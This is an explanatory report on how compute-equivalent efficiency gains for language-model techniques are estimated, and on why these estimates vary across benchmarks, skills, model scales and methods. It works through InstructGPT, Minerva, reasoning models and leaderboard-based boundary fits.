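# How estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains differ across benchmarks and skills

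## What a compute-equivalent gain measures and why it can differ by benchmark

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers train them in two stages. During pre-training, the network reads a very large text collection, predicting each next word fragment and adjusting itself after its errors. Post-training is everything afterwards, including instruction tuning (practice on sample requests with good answers) and reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a reward for answers that a person or an automatic checker approves). Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters (the network's adjustable internal numbers) by the number of text fragments the network reads, and then by six. The largest runs have probably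 passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU-Pro, for example, has difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems. Scores generally rise with training compute. They also rise when developers find better algorithms or better data, which reduce the compute needed to reach a given score. The size of this reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that one OpenAI technique, InstructGPT, produced a gain of more than 3,900 times on instruction following and no gain on many other language tests. This variation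 comes partly from how the gain is defined.

### From scores to logits

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. Small models score about as well as random guessing. Scores then rise by many points with each tenfold increase in compute, and finally level off near a perfect score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used S-curves to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. In its framework, a score depends on the model's capability, the benchmark's difficulty, and a slope particular to that benchmark, which sets how fast scores climb as capability passes the difficulty level.

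On an S-shaped curve, five percentage points near the ceiling represent far more progress than five points in the middle, so analysts convert scores to logits. The logit of a score p, written as a fraction, is ln(p/(1−p)). A score of 50% is 0 logits, 73% is 1, 88% is 2 and 95% is 3. On multiple-choice tests, analysts first subtract the score expected from guessing.

The conversion turns the S into a nearly straight line. The slope of that line, called the scaling slope, is how much the score rises when training compute grows tenfold and methods stay the same. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated a slope of 0.79 logits for MMLU-Pro from 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. At that slope, a tenfold increase in compute lifts a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

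### The definition and the formula behind it

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow, without an improvement, to match the score reached with it. Davidson and colleagues set it out in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and without the improvement, and record its score p.
2. Train a model with the same compute C and with the improvement, and record its score p\*.
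3. Estimate C', the training compute that would reach p\* without the improvement.
4. Divide: the gain is C'/C.

All the training has to be compute-optimal, meaning that no other balance of network size and data would reach the same score with less compute. A gain of 5 on a benchmark means that the improvement raises that score as much as five times the compute would. The improvement may still be less useful overall than five times the compute, since more compute tends to help in all domains and many techniques help in only one.

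The third step is the hard one in practice. Davidson and colleagues trained no models themselves and relied on published results, so they could often give only a lower bound. On one set of school math problems, a model with 6 billion parameters generated 100 candidate solutions and a second model picked the most promising. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that used neither technique. The larger model had taken about 26 times more compute to train, so the gain was at least 26. Where results exist for three or more model sizes, Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting a curve f from compute to score and inverting it, which gives a gain of f⁻¹(p\*)/C.

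With the straight line in logits, that backwards reading becomes a short formula. On benchmark b, without the improvement,

logit(score) = a_b + k_b × log10(C)

where k_b is the scaling slope and a_b is a constant. The improvement adds d_b logits at the same compute. C' is then the compute at which the old line reaches the new score:

a_b + k_b × log10(C') = a_b + k_b × log10(C) + d_b

The constant drops out, leaving log10(C'/C) = d_b/k_b, and so

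**C'/C = 10^(d_b/k_b)**

Mertens and colleagues use the same expression but treat a later release date as the improvement. Models from mid-2024 to early 2025 scored 0.692 logits higher on MMLU-Pro than models from the first year of the sample, controlling for compute and company. Dividing by the slope of 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so the later models did as well as earlier models that used 7.5 times as much compute.

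Suppose an improvement adds 0.5 logits on each of two benchmarks, raising a model's score from 50% to 62% on both. Suppose also that using ten times as much compute adds 1.0 logit on one benchmark but only 0.25 on the other.

| Logits added by the improvement | Scaling slope (logits per tenfold compute) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 times |
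| 2.0 | 1.0 | 100 times |

The gain in the last row is also 100, but there the slope stays steep and the improvement adds 2 logits, which would take the model from 50% to 88%. A large gain can therefore mean that the technique helps a skill a lot (a large numerator) or that scale helps it very little (a small denominator), and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

A shallow slope alone isn't enough to make gains differ. Suppose that one underlying capability drives every score, as Ho and colleagues assume for simplicity, and that extra compute and the improvement both act only through it. A benchmark that responds weakly to that capability then responds weakly to both. If its score rises by a quarter of the usual logits with scale, it also rises by a quarter of the usual logits with the improvement. The quarters cancel in d_b/k_b, so the gain is the same on every benchmark. Real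 dispersion, the spread of multipliers across benchmarks, skills or score levels, requires that the improvement and extra compute favour different skills. The improvement in the example appears to help the benchmarks equally, but relative to extra compute it favours the shallow one four to one.

### Where the formula strains

As the slope approaches zero, the gain approaches infinity, regardless of what the technique has achieved. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high figure may only mean that extra compute doesn't help on that benchmark. A negative slope is worse, because it can make a helpful technique look harmful. They found one on Aqua, a set of algebra word problems, while studying chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. Without the technique, the larger of two models happened to score lower than the smaller one, and the gain came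 out at 0.05, equivalent to losing 95% of the training compute. Yet the technique raised the larger model's accuracy by more than ten points, and Davidson and colleagues called the estimate meaningless.

The formula also assumes that an improvement raises the line equally at every scale. Effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain, relies on the same assumption. It counts methods that are ten times as efficient, on unchanged hardware, as ten times the compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues state explicitly that better methods and more compute are interchangeable only if gains don't vary with scale.

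There is evidence that some do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16, according to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by the research group Epoch AI. These were tiny training runs, and the measure was prediction error on text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to frontier models' benchmark scores. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the MMLU-Pro slope over their sample period, but their margins of error were wide enough to hide a sizeable one.

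If an improvement steepens the line, two definitions of compute-equivalent gain give different values. The first is the extra compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved one, which is still 10^(d_b/k_b), where k_b is the old slope. The second is the compute an improved model could give up and still match the unimproved model's score. This value is smaller because d_b is divided by the new, larger slope. Davidson and colleagues regard both definitions as valid and use the first.

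### Four spreads that look alike

"Efficiency multiplier" is a general term for how many times less compute or money is needed to reach the same score. When someone reports that these multipliers range from small to very large, the range may describe any of four things.

Compute-equivalent gains can differ across benchmarks even when the models and the method are the same. Mertens and colleagues found that the progress shared across the field over two years was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7.5 on MMLU-Pro and by 11 on MATH Level 5. That gap is much smaller than the one for InstructGPT, presumably because shared progress averages over many techniques with different strengths.

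A range of estimates may reflect different score levels on one benchmark or scale. Here analysts fix a score threshold and track the least training compute needed to reach it over time. If the formula held exactly, every threshold would show the same gain, so variation across thresholds suggests either that the straight-line relationship fails or that there are too few models. Ho and colleagues applied this direct method to their combined scale instead of a single test, and estimated that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year.

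Even models released by the same company on the same date differ in how efficiently they convert training compute into score. Mertens and colleagues ranked the major developers' models by this efficiency, after removing the effects of company and release period. On MMLU-Pro, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th; on MATH Level 5, the ratio was 186. With a slope of 0.79, the 41-fold difference in efficiency corresponds to a less dramatic difference in score of about 1.3 logits, the distance from 50% to 78%.

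Finally, estimates vary with the method used, sometimes widely even on the same data, and this variation is not evidence about skills. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls, and got a factor of 6 a year from their main method, 20 from an ordinary regression and a central figure of 10 from direct reading. Comparisons between papers usually involve other differences besides the method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a frontier fit, a trend line drawn only through models that reached a score threshold with less training compute than any earlier model. It finds that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025, against about 3 in the standard earlier estimate for 2012 to 2023. Both the method and the period differ, so the gap can't be attributed to either one.

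### Training compute is not price

Some efficiency multipliers measure changes in the cost of using a model rather than compute-equivalent gains. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. Cheaper hardware and market forces contribute to that decline, as do better algorithms.

Price and training compute can even move in opposite directions. A developer can train a small model for far longer than is compute-optimal, which wastes training compute but produces a model that is cheap to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute in training can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold. The buyer then pays a tenth as much, even though training has become less efficient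 by the definition of the compute-equivalent gain.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, also complicates the measurement of training compute. Analysts normally count only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, a figure that excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

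### Candidate explanations for the dispersion

Gains may differ across benchmarks because of real differences between the skills they test. Teaching a model to use a calculator improves its arithmetic and little else, so d_b is large on some benchmarks and zero on others. Some skills may also improve little with scale but much more with better data or a better training method.

Another possible cause is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers, exact or reworded, in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including scraped copies of the benchmark's files, blog posts that explain the solutions, and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher rank. Filters that search for matching text can miss paraphrases and translations. A leak raises d_b without any improvement in method, and the formula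 turns the same leak into a larger apparent gain where the slope is lower. A leak worth 0.5 logits looks like a 3.2-fold gain where the slope is 1.0 and a 100-fold gain where it is 0.25. Newer models have also had more chance to train on a benchmark that has been public for years, so analysts who compare models by release date may count leakage as progress.

Training on the test task means practising the format and type of question a benchmark uses, without having seen its actual questions. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses a different term, "domain-level contamination", for training data drawn from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of a randomly divided question set. Testing on new questions of the same type would expose a model that had memorised answers, but would not remove the benefit of practice. Such practice can happen without any intent to cheat. *Measuring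 what Matters* (2025) argues that years of effort on a popular benchmark select for techniques that suit that benchmark. Whether the resulting improvement counts as a real gain depends on how far the practised skill carries over to other tasks.

Noise also makes estimates differ. Benchmarks have a limited number of questions, outsiders often have to guess at training compute, and scores near the floor or ceiling are poor measures of ability. A fitted slope may rest on two or three models, and because the slope sits in an exponent, a small error in it can change the estimated gain a lot. In the example above, a slope of 0.20 instead of 0.25 turns a gain of 100 into one of 316. Extrapolating from a single pair of models can distort estimates much more. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around five times less training compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken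 as an annual trend, this pair implies an improvement of 5^12, or some 244 million times a year. Selection adds bias as well, since researchers who introduce a technique have reason to report the benchmarks on which it looks best. Davidson and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the highest published gains.

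## One technique measured on several benchmarks

Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to estimate compute-equivalent gains for many techniques. They reviewed fourteen ways of improving a model after pre-training, from better prompts to fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of text). Most of their figures are lower bounds, each from a pair in which a smaller model with the technique outscored a larger model without it. Where several pairs qualified, they usually kept the highest compute ratio. This gives the tightest bound if the scores are exact, but if they are noisy, it also favours pairs in which the smaller model won by chance.

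Some techniques came with scores on several benchmarks, and their gains vary widely.

| Technique | Highest gain | Lower gains |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT: training on human demonstrations and rankings | over 3,900 on instruction following | over 130 on three language tests, none on many others |
| Minerva: fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | over 67 on MATH and OCWCourses | about 5 on GSM8k and MMLU-STEM |
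| Minerva with majority voting | over 2,000 on the same two | over 6 on the same two |
| Toolformer: learning to use tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | over 7 on question answering, none in translation |
| Memory retrieval: looking up similar text | 43 on Wikitext103 | 8 to 17 on C4, almost none on two others |
| Few-shot prompting: showing solved examples | over 26 on SuperGLUE | about 2 on two question-answering tests |

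Part of this variation comes from how well the tools suit each benchmark. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to call a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. Where a tool suited the test, Toolformer could outperform GPT-3, which took 20 times as much compute to train. But Toolformer didn't improve significantly at translation, even though it had a translator. Davidson and colleagues also warn that the estimate is less reliable because Toolformer was compared with models from other families.

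### Where the 3,900 comes from

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and a separate model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that would rank highly. OpenAI did this at three sizes: 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Each model's score is its win rate, the share of comparisons in which contractors preferred its answer to that of the largest model that had only the fine-tuning.

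Davidson and colleagues read three steps off the published chart of win rates:

1. A well-chosen prompt improved plain GPT-3 more than a 130-fold increase in size did.
2. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on the prompted model by more than a 30-fold increase in size.
3. Reinforcement learning improved on the fine-tuned model by more than a 130-fold increase in size.

All versions of GPT-3 were trained on the same amount of text, so the ratio of their sizes is also the ratio of their training compute. The 130 is 175 billion parameters divided by 1.3 billion, and the 30 is evidently 175 billion divided by 6 billion. Prompting isn't part of InstructGPT, so the higher estimate multiplies only the last two factors, giving 30 × 130 = 3,900. (A footnote in the paper still has 4 × 130 = 520, apparently left over from an earlier draft.) The lower estimate of 130 comes directly from three language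 tests on which the smallest InstructGPT model scored higher than the largest GPT-3.

The estimated 3,900-fold gain is an extrapolation, since no two models in the study differ in compute by that much. Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the largest GPT-3, which supports a gain of over 130-fold. The 3,900 figure also assumes that fine-tuning, worth a factor of 30 to a model with 6 billion parameters, is worth the same factor to one with 175 billion. It therefore implies a comparison with a plain GPT-3 of about 5 trillion parameters, which nobody trained. Davidson and colleagues themselves suspect that combining techniques usually yields less than the product of their separate gains.

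The prompting step required no training compute but gave an efficiency gain of more than 130-fold, and including it would have brought the total gain to over 500,000-fold. Gains this large are possible only when plain models barely improve with scale, which suggests that size helped little here.

Still, the improvement was large. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time (a lead of 1.7 logits), and to those of a prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (0.9 logits). Contractors who had produced none of the training data ranked the models in much the same way. The main reservation is that reinforcement learning had optimised InstructGPT for exactly this kind of human preference, so Davidson and colleagues call the measure overly optimistic. The test requests also came from the same source as the training requests, though from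 different customers.

InstructGPT's large gain over GPT-3 on typical requests doesn't extend to every instruction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested both families at four sizes on removing offensive words from a sentence, and performance depended almost entirely on model size. From the smallest model to the largest, plain GPT-3 rose from 1% to 38.5% and InstructGPT from 1.6% to 35.6%.

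### InstructGPT's scores by model size

With the full results in Ouyang and colleagues, we can separate improvement from slope on the other tests. The scores below are for models that saw no solved examples of the task, except on TruthfulQA, where the prompt included six sample questions and answers.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 175 billion |
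|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 31.2 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 71.2 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| Summarising news (word overlap) | 18.2 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 22.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday sense) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite answers based on a popular misconception. The smallest InstructGPT model answers 29.7% of them truthfully and the largest GPT-3 answers 28.4%, which counts as a more than 130-fold efficiency gain. But the smallest plain GPT-3 scored 31.2%, so the same comparison would show that gain even if no technique had been applied.

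At the largest size, however, InstructGPT raised the share of true and informative answers from 25.1% to 68.9%, or 1.9 logits. GPT-3 gains only about 0.16 logits on this test per tenfold increase in compute, so the improvement would be equivalent to nearly a trillion times the compute. At HellaSwag's much steeper slope of about 0.6, it would be equivalent to roughly 1,300 times. The technique had a large effect here, but the flat slope inflated the trillionfold estimate so much that it is meaningless. The size of the improvement also depends on the prompt. When the prompt added an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless certain, the share rose only from 24% to 32%.

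The two summarisation tests are the other source of the 130. Their published scores are identical to three decimal places for all twelve models, which looks like a copying error, so they should probably count as one test. On that test, a 130-fold increase in size added only 1.4 points to plain GPT-3, so almost any visible improvement would have beaten scaling. InstructGPT scored 3.2 points higher than plain GPT-3 at the smallest size.

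HellaSwag tests whether models can pick the sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and plain GPT-3's score on it rises steeply with size. The largest InstructGPT model scored 2.6 points higher than plain GPT-3 of the same size, which the logit formula converts to an efficiency gain of about 1.9 after subtracting the score expected from guessing. "No gain" therefore slightly understates the result on HellaSwag, and it overstates the result on DROP. The largest InstructGPT model scored below the smallest plain GPT-3 on DROP, which is equivalent to losing over 99% of the training compute. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the loss shrank to two points, so it probably came more from answering in the wrong form than from reading less well.

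### Minerva and the difference between hard and easy tests

Minerva is Google's PaLM model after further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, cleaned with the formulas preserved. Davidson and colleagues report gains of about 5 on "STEM" benchmarks and over 67 on "math" benchmarks. The two groups differ in difficulty rather than subject, despite their names. Even the largest PaLM model without this training scored below 9% on both "math" benchmarks. The "STEM" group includes GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, while the "math" group includes OCWCourses, whose problems come from MIT courses on subjects such as solid-state chemistry and special relativity.

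*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) gives scores for PaLM and Minerva at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The table's estimates use the logit formula at 8 billion parameters, with the slope calculated from plain PaLM's scores at 8 and 540 billion.

| Benchmark | PaLM, 8 to 540 billion | Minerva, 8 billion | Logits added | Slope | Gain from logits | Gain in Davidson and colleagues |
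|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% to 8.8% | 14.1% | 2.4 | 1.0 | 225 | 1,700 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% to 7.1% | 7.7% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 84 | 67 |
| GSM8k | 4.1% to 56.5% | 16.2% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 | 5 |

Fine-tuning added about 12 percentage points on both MATH and GSM8k, while scaling up plain PaLM added 7 on MATH and 52 on GSM8k. Measured in logits, fine-tuning helped more on MATH, because improving from 1.5% is harder than improving from 4.1%. But most of the gap between the two estimated gains still comes from the slope, meaning how steeply scores rise with scale. With GSM8k's slope, the gain on MATH would be about 19 instead of 225.

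The estimated gain depends as much on the choice of curve as on the choice of benchmark. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to raw percentages and estimated a gain of 1.2 million on MATH from majority voting (generating many solutions and submitting the most common answer). They call some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute this to the straight-line fit. Fitting a straight line to the logits of the same scores gives about 1,200. The lower bound of 67 on OCWCourses comes from scores of 7.7% and 7.1% on 272 problems, a difference of about two problems.

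### Objections to the method

Published model families come in few sizes, so the method can measure gains only coarsely. With GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, the only possible ratios are about 5, 30 and 130. A true gain of 4 shows up as no gain, and a true gain of 1,000 as "over 130". Davidson and colleagues respond that most of their figures are only lower bounds and that a fitted curve can sometimes fill the gaps, but such a fit can be badly wrong, as it was for Minerva.

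Davidson and colleagues also accept that researchers pick benchmarks that flatter their techniques, and are more likely to include larger plain models for comparison when scaling improves results little. TruthfulQA seems to be an example of this. One of InstructGPT's figures of over 130 comes from it, as does the gain of over 220 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a web browser, and some of its questions were chosen specifically because GPT-3 got them wrong. Davidson and colleagues reply that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together. That is a fair defence of their claim that the typical technique is worth more than a factor of 5. It is a weaker defence of the spread they report, because the spread depends on the extreme estimates and selection pushes those in one direction.

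Another objection is that the gain counts only training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. Majority voting made Minerva take at least 64 times as much compute to run on the harder tests, and rating 100 candidate solutions with a second model takes about 200 times as much as producing one. Davidson and colleagues list this extra compute in a separate column and point out that a single use still takes very little compared with a training run, but the total adds up for anyone serving millions of users. InstructGPT and Toolformer take no more compute to run than plain models of the same size, so extra running compute can't explain the figure of 3,900.

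Gains also change with scale. By the same logit calculation, Minerva's gain on MATH falls from 225 at 8 billion parameters to 44 at 540 billion, and its gain on GSM8k falls from 6 to about 1. Differences in training may explain part of the decline, since the smallest model was trained further on 164 billion text fragments and the largest on only 26 billion. Other techniques work better on larger models. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at two sizes and found that some techniques hurt the smaller model and had almost no net effect on the larger. Others helped at both sizes, with a combined gain of up to 3.5. Because gains depend on scale, Davidson and colleagues measure each one at the scale of the original paper and do not extrapolate. Their rows are therefore hard to compare, since each describes a different size of model.

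Their second analysis of chain-of-thought prompting shows how much the estimated gain can depend on the choice of models and tests. With PaLM, the gain was about 9 on school mathematics and over 67 on a puzzle that involves joining letters. With newer models and mostly less mathematical tests, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. They attribute the drop partly to the tests and partly to PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. This made scaling seem less effective than it is, which inflated the estimated gain from the technique.

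### Reasoning training since 2024

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning model". Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) measures the compute-equivalent gain from this technique. It estimates the gain from an S-curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT series, using the ordinary model that the reasoning model was probably built from as the baseline.

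On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimated efficiency gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about 9x. Estimates for GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value around 10x. One version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as high on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The order of the benchmarks differed between companies, with OpenAI's models gaining more on the mock AIME than on MATH and Anthropic's gaining more on MATH. At least part of the variation must therefore come from noise or from how each company trained its models.

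These gains also combine the effects of better training and longer thinking. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and attributes roughly half the gain to each source. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. Extended thinking made the model produce 10 to 20 times as much text, so half the gain requires much more computation whenever the model runs. The pairings are also partly guesswork, since the companies don't disclose which model they started from.

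About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. The clearest cases were GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative fiction. OpenAI also reportedly saw little improvement in personal writing and editing. The suggested explanation is that a computer can check a mathematical answer automatically, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, while the quality of a story is hard to score. This fits most of the evidence, but reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended creative answers. Benchmarks overrepresent tasks with checkable answers, so the share of tasks that don't benefit from reasoning is probably higher than 10% in people's everyday work.

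In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of controlled experiment that Davidson and colleagues had called for. One large teacher model answered the same questions twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. Student models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then learned from either the full reasoning or the plain answers. Only the form of the training answers differed. The table shows scores for the 3-billion-parameter student after general-purpose training. The last column applies the ladder method, assuming that all sizes were pre-trained on the same amount of text.

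| Type of test | Plain student, 3 billion | Reasoning student, 3 billion | Smallest plain student that scores higher | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | 72.0 | 75.6 | 7 billion | 1 to 2.3 |
| General, open-ended | 52.2 | 64.7 | 14 billion | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 60.3 | 70.9 | 14 billion | 2.3 to 4.7 |
| Mathematics, open-ended | 39.9 | 55.4 | none | over 4.7 |

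The gains differ in the expected direction, but they are far below the thousands. Reasoning could even lower smaller students' scores. For a student with 0.5 billion parameters, it lowered general multiple-choice scores by 6 points and, when the training questions were purely mathematical, lowered scores on general open-ended tasks by 24 points.

Reasoning answers are 5 to 20 times as long as plain ones, so training on them takes more compute. The advantage of reasoning mostly disappears when Boizard and colleagues match students by the compute spent on this training. On general multiple-choice tests, a plain student with 7 billion parameters did about as well as a reasoning student with 3 billion and needed a fifth of the training compute. On open-ended mathematics, a reasoning student still needed 1.6 times as much compute as a plain student of similar accuracy. Reasoning kept up only on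 open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above. However, the comparison leaves out pre-training, which takes more compute for the larger plain student. For a developer who also has to pre-train the model, reasoning would compare more favorably than these figures suggest.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint formula for pretraining and reinforcement learning and finds that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with total compute. Epoch AI assumed that reasoning training added less than 20% to the compute of early reasoning models, which made it safe to ignore. As reasoning training takes up a larger share, estimates of efficiency gains that leave it out will overstate how much compute was saved.

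Recent studies still find flat slopes of accuracy against model size. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) tested a range of models on 201 Japanese riddles. Reasoning models solved about 19% and the others about 9%, a difference of roughly 0.8 logits, but parameter count didn't predict accuracy. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), model size alone explained 9% of the variation in success among 19 open models, while size and type of training together explained 89%. Parameter count is a rough proxy for training compute, and these models differed in many other ways, but slopes this flat would inflate any compute-equivalent gain calculated from them.

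Several 2026 studies measure the improvement from reasoning without converting it into compute, and they find that it varies much less. *GIM* (2026) estimates ability in logits at different settings for how long a model thinks. Going from low to medium thinking added 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive problems, 0.37 on quantitative problems and 0.17 on constraint-satisfaction problems. Going from medium to high added the most on logical reasoning, at 0.26, and about half as much on world knowledge. In *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial questions, reasoning mode added an average of 3.5 points across six pairs of models, at about 2.5 times the cost. The score rose from 85% to 98% in one pair, fell by 2 points in another, and rose by 1 to 4 points in most of the others. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) tested text classification. For one large model, step-by-step prompting raised the sarcasm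 detection score from 54 to 61 but left the score for judging the sentiment of film reviews at 94, where there was little room to improve.

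## Training compute and scores across many released models

Measuring a technique directly takes matched models with and without it, and developers seldom publish such pairs. The alternative is to work from models that are already public. Researchers record each model's benchmark score, release date and training compute, then fit an equation that separates the effect of compute from the effect of date. For model i, Mertens and colleagues use

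**logit(score_i) = a + k × log10(C_i) + d_period + v_developer + e_i**

Here k is the scaling slope, and d is the advantage, in logits, of models from a later period over models from the first period at equal compute. The term v is the same kind of advantage for a developer, and e is the remainder for the individual model. As before, 10^(d/k) is the efficiency multiplier in training compute, and v and e convert the same way.

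Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so it can be hard to tell from the equation which of the two raised the score. The date term also includes gains from leaked questions and practice on the test format. According to Epoch AI, relaxing some of the usual statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

### Halving every eight months

The best-known estimate is a single number for the whole field. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. Their scores measure only how well a model predicts the next word in two standard text collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. The analysis starts from a scaling law in which prediction error L depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

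L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. The method allows each parameter and each word of text to count for more every year, and estimates the rate of increase that best fits the data. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given error halves about every 8 months, falling by a factor of 2.8 a year.

The preprint gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, equivalent to yearly gains of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The published version gave a wider interval of 2 to 22 months, or 1.5 to 64 times a year, even though its confidence level was only 90%. Later writers often quote "3 times a year" as if it were firm, but the published interval includes most of the much faster estimates that followed.

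Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation. The version that best predicted held-out models, by a small margin, allowed a different rate of efficiency gain for each text collection. They preferred a version with one shared rate because it had two fewer parameters and was easier to interpret.

Comparing families of models makes it easier to separate the effects of compute and release date, provided each family used one recipe at several sizes. The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues estimated its scaling slope this way. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families on HellaSwag, including Gopher from 2021 and Cerebras-GPT from 2023, and estimates a gain of tenfold or more without distillation or synthetic data. HellaSwag scores rise steeply with size, so a flat slope can't have inflated that estimate.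 InstructGPT's gain on the same test was only about 1.9, which suggests better pre-training helped this skill far more than instruction tuning did.

### The best score attainable at each level of compute

Estimating progress separately for each benchmark requires many more models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 5,000 existing results. Most came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested downloadable models under uniform conditions until March 2025. The researchers then tested over 2,000 more models, released up to March 2026. Most entries are post-trained variants of a few dozen base models. The compute figure covers only the base model's pre-training, so it leaves out compute used in post-training.

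Zhang and colleagues estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute do not exceed, rather than the average score. They fit this boundary as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. The fitting rule penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. They do not use the single best score because outliers would dominate it. For example, one variant of a small Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best variant of the same base model scored 8%.

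To see whether the boundary moves, they divided the leaderboard's models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted the curve to the models from one period and counted how many from the next period exceeded it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Movement of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following checkable instructions | 83% | rose early, then settled |
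| BBH | varied reasoning puzzles | 70% | steady |
| MMLU-Pro | academic subjects | 56% | steady |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | 54% | kept rising |
| MUSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 54% | steady |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42% | steady |

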